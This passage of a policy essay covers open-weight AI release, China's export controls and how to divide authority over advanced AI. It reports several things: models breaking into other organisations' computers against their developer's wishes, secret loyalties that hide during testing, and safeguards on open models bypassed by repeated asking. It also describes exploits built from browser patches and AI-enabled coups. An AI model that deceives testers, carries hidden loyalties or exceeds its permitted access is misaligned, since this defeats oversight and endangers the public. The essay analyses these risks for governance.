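The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. But companies now do much of their training by having models attempt tasks, and the paper describes the outcome in that case as uncertain. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and a developer who only publishes model weights gets much less feedback.

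A small difference in loss can also come with an important difference in ability. Only a little text involves arithmetic, so a model that can't add may predict text nearly as well as one that can. In a contest such as a sprint, a small advantage may be enough to win nearly every time. Even the date of the peak is uncertain, since an older version of the formula gives about ten years.

The paper's evidence is mixed. Cheap models were catching up with the best models on one benchmark, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive and, if anything, suggested that the gap was constant or growing. The argument gives a reason to expect power to spread eventually, but it only weakly supports a policy that depends on this happening within a few years.

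### Release can't be undone

The main objection to open release is that a mistake is permanent. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

In practice they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open models has been similar.

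Supporters of open release reply that defenders get the same tools. A small software company can search its own code for flaws without being on a White House list, and independent researchers can check what a model does. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

The autumn of 2026 was the first real test of this reply in cybersecurity. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of disaster. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert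 also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how people maintain software.

A few weeks without reported attacks can't settle the question, because attackers don't announce what they have found. Disclosure is often how defenders get a flaw repaired, and a disclosed flaw is not itself an attack.

Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before all users receive the update, so attackers can use the code to find flaws that some users still have. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 these fixes and had it work out the flaws. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. One attack could take files from a user's computer if the user merely visited a web page.

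The attacks worked only until users got the update, and a criminal would still have had to lure people to the page. But a defender with the same model couldn't have prevented the attacks just by finding the flaw, because Mozilla had already found and fixed it. Preventing them required delivering updates faster. Equal access to AI therefore helps a software company with good engineers more than a hospital that updates its computers twice a year.

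The closed companies' lead gives defenders some time. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing partners used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already made restricting access to Mythos pointless. That seems too strong, because a temporary restriction can still help if people fix flaws while it lasts.

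The reply is weaker for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology. The model refused none of the tasks, which covered knowledge that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so answers to such questions are not enough. But a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and make, so defenders with the same model would still be much slower than an attacker who succeeded. One could reasonably accept open release of a model that is good at hacking but oppose it for one that gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

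### Delay, vetting and public computers

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it first let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

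Z.ai chose which partners could use the model before it published the weights, so the delay briefly concentrated access. The partners lost this advantage when the weights were published. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and this restriction has no end date.

How long to delay a release depends on how fast people can make repairs. Z.ai's delay lasted at most a few weeks, which might be long enough to repair a browser but not hospital equipment. A six-month delay would protect more people, but added to a lag of 93 days, it would leave users of open models about nine months behind. A competitor might also publish a similar model first, in which case waiting would achieve very little.

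Vetted access serves people who need to study a model's weights but don't need a copy. A developer or public institute could let researchers examine and alter the model on a secure computer. This would avoid a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. But it leaves the developer in control, and the developer could turn away its critics. An independent panel with published criteria would be a better judge of applications.

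Public computers can give more people the means to train a model, which neither option does. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. Others can check the training or build on it from the beginning, which open weights alone don't allow. The government that pays for the computers might gain power over who uses them, so it matters whether an independent body allocates computing time. Public computers also have to be large enough to train a model people want to use.

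### Open models and China's export controls

Most of the best open models come from a few Chinese companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four important releases from the first ten months of 2026, all from Z.ai or Moonshot. Alibaba, which develops its own Qwen models, is also a financial backer of Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called this routine management of trade.

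Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces even if the models themselves were on the list, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Chinese government wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or runs it on servers abroad.

Open release seems to be among the activities Beijing wants to oversee, because it lets people abroad run a model on their own servers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later, so the draft hadn't stopped open release.

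Registration could still give the Chinese government a say over the next model. Foreign users can keep the copies they have, but they can't make Z.ai or Moonshot publish another, and an old copy loses value quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later. US policy could have a similar effect on American developers. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it.

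If the Chinese releases stopped, users could turn to Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months further behind on Raschka's measure. The initial loss would be modest, but users would then depend heavily on Amazon's willingness to keep publishing.

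## Dividing authority among branches of government, companies and the public

Open weights and rival developers help people who need another source of AI. They do less to stop a president or chief executive who already controls the most capable models and wants to use them to take power. To guard against that, researchers have proposed splitting authority over advanced AI among legislatures, courts, regulators, companies and the public. The European Union's AI Act already divides authority in several such ways, but the European Commission makes almost all the decisions about frontier models.

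### Why a coup might need fewer people

Seizing a country has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to run ministries, and any of them can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to act on their orders, and about two and a half hours later the 190 legislators who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed the president four months later, credited this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

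In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and obey whoever gives the orders, a leader no longer needs to persuade people to cooperate. A developer could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but works for one person. That loyalty might pass to later models, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and outsiders might not know that it exists.

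80,000 Hours points out that a coup may need only a small force, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Someone with a large lead in hacking could also disable or take over many military AI systems at once.

Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since companies use their newest models before customers get them. Researchers have trained models with hidden aims in the laboratory, but nobody has publicly reported a commercial model with a secret loyalty to one person. No army is known to have automated enough of its work for one person to command it without soldiers. The full scenario is therefore speculative, but safeguards would have to be in place before it arose, because a leader who already had such a force could ignore any new rule.

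### The alignment trap

Much safety research aims to make AI models do what the people in charge of them want. According to an argument called the alignment trap, this could help tyrants. Even the worst dictators have been limited by subordinates who lie to them, disobey or pursue their own ambitions. An AI system that reliably follows instructions does none of this, so each improvement in control makes the system more useful to whoever controls it. People who badly want power may also put more effort into using AI this way than others put into defending themselves. And because a controllable product sells better, safety research may attract investment and speed up AI development. Supporters of the argument conclude that researchers should consider keeping their safety methods private.

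Critics reply that AI nobody can control would be no improvement, since people would then lose power to the AI itself. They also point out that some kinds of safety research are less useful than others to someone plotting to seize power. An experiment showing that a model deceives its developers gives such a person no new tool and might even deter them. "AI control" (monitoring and restricting a model in case it is untrustworthy) probably helps them less than alignment (training the model to have the goals its developers intend).

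An attempted coup could also make an AI takeover more likely, because a plotter who couldn't rely on people would have to trust AI systems with weapons and secrets and would have hardly anyone to supervise them.

Keeping safety methods private would probably make the original problem worse, because the few companies that developed them would be the only ones with AI they could rely on. But the argument shows that reliable obedience isn't enough. Somebody also has to decide whom a model should obey and what it should refuse to do for anyone.

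### Safeguards inside the company

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including a head of state or the developer's own chief executive. A military AI system trained this way would put the law before its commander's orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea. Such training should stop a plotter who states the plan openly, but one who splits it into small tasks might get help with each, because a request to schedule guards or map power lines looks harmless. Anyone who has the model's weights may also be able to retrain it to stop refusing.

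Such refusals could also cause a dispute with the government. The US Defense Department fought Anthropic over two limits in a contract and might object more strongly to limits in the model itself. A law that required the same refusals from every supplier would stop a department from choosing the supplier whose models refuse least.

Auditors looking for secret loyalties would check the training data, read the records of who changed the model and try to provoke disloyal behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only send the model questions failed. Auditors therefore need much more access than customers get.

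Even that may not be enough, since a spy agency would probably hide a loyalty better than researchers setting a test would. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Someone has to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and colleagues may notice. Planting one becomes riskier if the law protects whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution and lets them report to a court or a legislative committee as well as to the executive. Employees of secret government projects would need the same protection, and security-cleared people to report to. Whistleblowing will become a weaker safeguard as AI takes over more of the work inside AI companies, because fewer people will be there to notice.

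### Strong models for legislatures, courts and journalists

Davidson and colleagues also want several independent institutions to have strong AI, so that no small group has it alone. Suppose a government uses AI to draft 900 emergency regulations in a week. Ten lawyers working for the legislature would need 90 working days to read them all if each read one a day. With a model as capable as the government's, they might find the worst ones in a day or two. A court could check the government's evidence just as quickly, and journalists could search the documents for contradictions.

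This works only if the government can't cut off access, as the June export letter would have done to any parliament that relied on Anthropic's newest models. A legislature could keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup, though that model would be some months behind. The legislature would also need its own budget and technical staff.

If officials decide who counts as a journalist when granting access, they can leave out their critics. But a newsroom mostly needs help with documents rather than hacking, so it could use models that anyone can buy. Only a few security-cleared people working for the legislature and the courts would need the most dangerous capabilities, mainly to check the government's claims about those capabilities.

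An imaginary scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how shared authority can fail. A council of officials and company executives runs all American AI development. One company has only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the AI that advises the council, and the advice is subtly biased towards the company. The other six members could outvote the company but don't realise they need to. Public institutions would be safer with AI from several developers, because one model's advice could expose a bias in another's.

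### Expiry dates and separate offices

Governments often take extra powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn that AI systems introduced in an emergency, such as contact-tracing apps or expanded predictive policing, can become routine in the same way. They propose that authority for such systems expire automatically and that an independent board be able to revoke it earlier.

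An expiry date does little to limit a power if the holder can renew it. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents have extended the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades. A better rule would require the legislature to approve any renewal.

Separating the jobs of setting rules, testing models and punishing companies guards against a different abuse, in which an official uses these powers to punish a particular company. The NSA's director now has a part in both setting rules and testing models. If one agency wrote the rules, another tested the models and a tribunal decided on penalties, an official who wanted to punish Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would need help from people in all three. For this safeguard to work, those people would have to answer to different superiors. The bills in Congress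 would divide the work in other ways, through private verifiers and state laws.

### A constitution with four actors

*The Digital Gorilla* combines many of these ideas in a constitutional proposal. Political thinkers usually describe a balance among the people, the state and companies. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues add some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", though they don't claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal rights. An AI system qualifies if others treat its outputs as decisions, have to adjust to it and can't easily bypass it. A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze accounts is one example.

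Each actor can hold five kinds of power: money, control of information, influence over opinion, legal authority and physical force. Each can also act on the others, as these examples from the proposal show:

| | On people | On the state | On companies | On AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | — | Votes, protests | Strikes, lawsuits, consumer choice | Refusal to use them |
| State | Law enforcement, surveillance | — | Regulation, antitrust law, taxes | Bans, export controls, kill switches |
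| Companies | Prices, product design | Lobbying, regulatory capture, ownership of infrastructure | — | Ownership, control of training data |
| AI systems | Manipulation of choices | Misinformation, changes too fast for regulators | Automated decisions, disrupted markets | — |

Many of the checks that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list aren't checks in the usual sense. A strike can restrain a company that abuses its power, but misinformation and regulatory capture don't make a government behave better. The table is more useful as a guide to who can influence whom. For example, it shows that a kill switch meant to restrain AI systems also strengthens the state.

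The proposed institutions are either local or central. Locally, communities could reject an AI system after an assessment of its effects, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. People could override AI decisions in high-stakes matters, and an AI system's authority to decide would expire unless renewed. Centrally, independent bodies could demand evidence and impose penalties. The law would bar AI from deciding matters such as criminal sentencing and asylum, and organisations using AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affected. The public would also have AI infrastructure that no company controlled.

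Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn against dividing power too little or too much. A single central authority is brittle, because its mistakes affect everyone. With too many independent authorities, places may compete to offer the laxest rules, and nobody may be able to handle a crisis. They also describe "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall. They recommend a small centre with real authority and local bodies that can act quickly.

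They would judge the balance by measures such as market concentration, the spread of computing power and public trust, with some thresholds set in advance. A law might, for instance, require the legislature to hold a review whenever one developer controls more than 40% of frontier computing power. Officials then couldn't put off the review by calling the concentration temporary.

The proposal gives little detail on who would appoint the central bodies or settle disputes between the layers, and it leaves legal responsibility for harm to later work. Counting AI systems as a separate actor can also mislead. When OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers against the company's wishes, it made some sense to treat them as separate from OpenAI. But a government with a perfectly obedient model is one much stronger actor rather than two that balance each other. Davidson and colleagues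 describe this danger.

### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both AI systems for particular purposes, such as choosing job applicants, and the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that different authorities enforce the rules for each.

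National authorities police most AI systems, and the Act separates their roles fairly thoroughly. In each country, a "notifying authority" approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. These organisations must be independent of the developers whose systems they test. A "market surveillance authority" checks products already on sale and can impose fines.

Much of this isn't working yet. Countries had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. The rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

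For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the Act divides much less power:

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, which it is part of | Demand documents, test the model, seek changes or withdrawal from sale, and fine the developer, all on the Commission's behalf |
| Scientific Panel | The Commission | Warn the AI Office about serious risks and advise it |
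| AI Board | Each member state sends one person | Advise and coordinate |
| Advisory Forum | The Commission | Advise |
| National authorities | Member states | Police many products built on the model, but not the model itself |
| EU courts | Member states' governments appoint the judges | Overturn the Commission's decisions and change its fines |

The Commission writes guidance for developers, investigates them and decides on penalties, so nobody outside it takes part in a decision until a company goes to court. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that the Scientific Panel has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers, and that no more than three may come from any one EU country. But if the panel warns that a model is dangerous, the Commission decides whether to act.

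The courts are the strongest check on the Commission. A developer can ask them to annul an order, and judges can suspend it in the meantime. But the full process can be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the courts didn't finally overturn it until 2024. If an order took a developer's model off the market, getting judges to suspend it quickly would matter much more to the developer than the eventual ruling.

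### The Commission's first months in charge

The European Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. Euronews (2026) said in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 people.

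Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Commission still depended on the companies for basic facts. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

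An open letter from several civil society groups similarly complained, in Uuk's summary, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to check these claims independently, such as how much computation a model used and how it performed in tests. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with its own tests and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

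The public has a small part too. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach, companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and people who work with developers can report confidentially. The AI Office could learn things this way that developers leave out, but a complainant can't make it act.

Power over frontier models is therefore only partly divided. Developers still decide what to train, keep the weights, choose their customers and do most of the testing. The Commission can overrule a developer's decision to release a model, though judges can overturn its ruling. But the Commission's powers are public, unlike the White House's review rules, so a developer that got an order like the June export letter would at least know which rule it was accused of breaking.

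The Act also does little to prevent a coup, because it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could comply fully in its civilian offices and still build an army of obedient machines. The Commission could treat a company unfairly, but it has no troops and couldn't easily use its powers to take over a country.

### When there isn't time for a vote

One objection to dividing authority is that emergencies require fast action. If a model escapes from a laboratory and starts breaking into hospital computer systems, five institutions shouldn't have to agree before somebody shuts it down.

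AI safety and security measures don't have to concentrate power if the rules make temporary restrictions easy to impose and lasting powers hard to obtain. One official could suspend a model briefly, but a judge would decide on any extension, and only the legislature could let the government take over the model for its own use. South Korea's constitution worked roughly like this in 2024. The president could declare martial law alone, but a majority of the legislature could end it, and voted to do so within hours of the declaration.

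Someone plotting a coup might also use a power to shut down AI quickly, switching off the models that the legislature and the press rely on just as the coup began. The law could let an official disconnect the legislature's model from the internet but not turn it off. That would contain most escapes and still leave legislators with a working model.

A legislature might still take weeks to approve a useful defence against a foreign attack, and an institution whose consent is required can demand favours in return. These are reasons to require several approvals for only a few decisions, such as giving AI control of weapons or letting one group have exclusive use of a much stronger model.

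### When one party controls every check

The more serious objection to dividing authority is that separate institutions may serve the same people. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that the branches of the US government check each other mainly when different parties control them. Members of Congress usually have little wish to investigate a president of their own party. If the White House and Congress shared oversight of AI, the strength of that check could therefore change greatly after an election, even if the law stayed the same.

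The United States is about to see such a change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so from January 2027 they can hold hearings and demand documents about the White House's list of trusted partners and its unpublished review rules. A Democratic president would face much less of this scrutiny from a Democratic Congress.

Designers can reduce the problem by giving some powers to whichever party is out of office. The opposition could appoint one of the auditors, for instance, and a minority of a committee could demand a model's test results. Members of oversight bodies could serve long terms that end in different years, so that no single election replaces them all. These bodies, like the five keyholders for AI chips, divide power only if no one person can appoint or dismiss a majority of their members.

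None of this would stop a determined majority from changing the law. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. A good design can force them to do so openly, through votes and court cases that take time and give others a chance to resist.

Safeguards are also easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit from them. 80,000 Hours points out that even among the powerful, most people have an interest in preventing an extreme concentration of power, since a rival might end up with it. Republicans and Democrats are in that position now, because neither party knows who will be president in 2029.
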